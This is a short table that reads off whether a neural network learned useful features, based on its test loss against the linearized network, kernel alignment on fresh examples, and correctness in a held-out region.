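| Test loss compared with the linearized network | Alignment on fresh examples | Held-out region | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Unchanged | Correct | The starting features already suited the task |
| Equal | Unchanged | Wrong | Reweighting the starting features was enough for familiar inputs only |
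| Lower | Rises only with true labels | Correct | The network learned useful features that also work in this region |
| Lower | Rises only with true labels | Wrong | The new features help on familiar inputs, but the network did not learn the full rule or the data did not determine it |
| Higher | Unchanged or lower, although the kernel changed | Wrong | The features changed in a way that hurt generalization |
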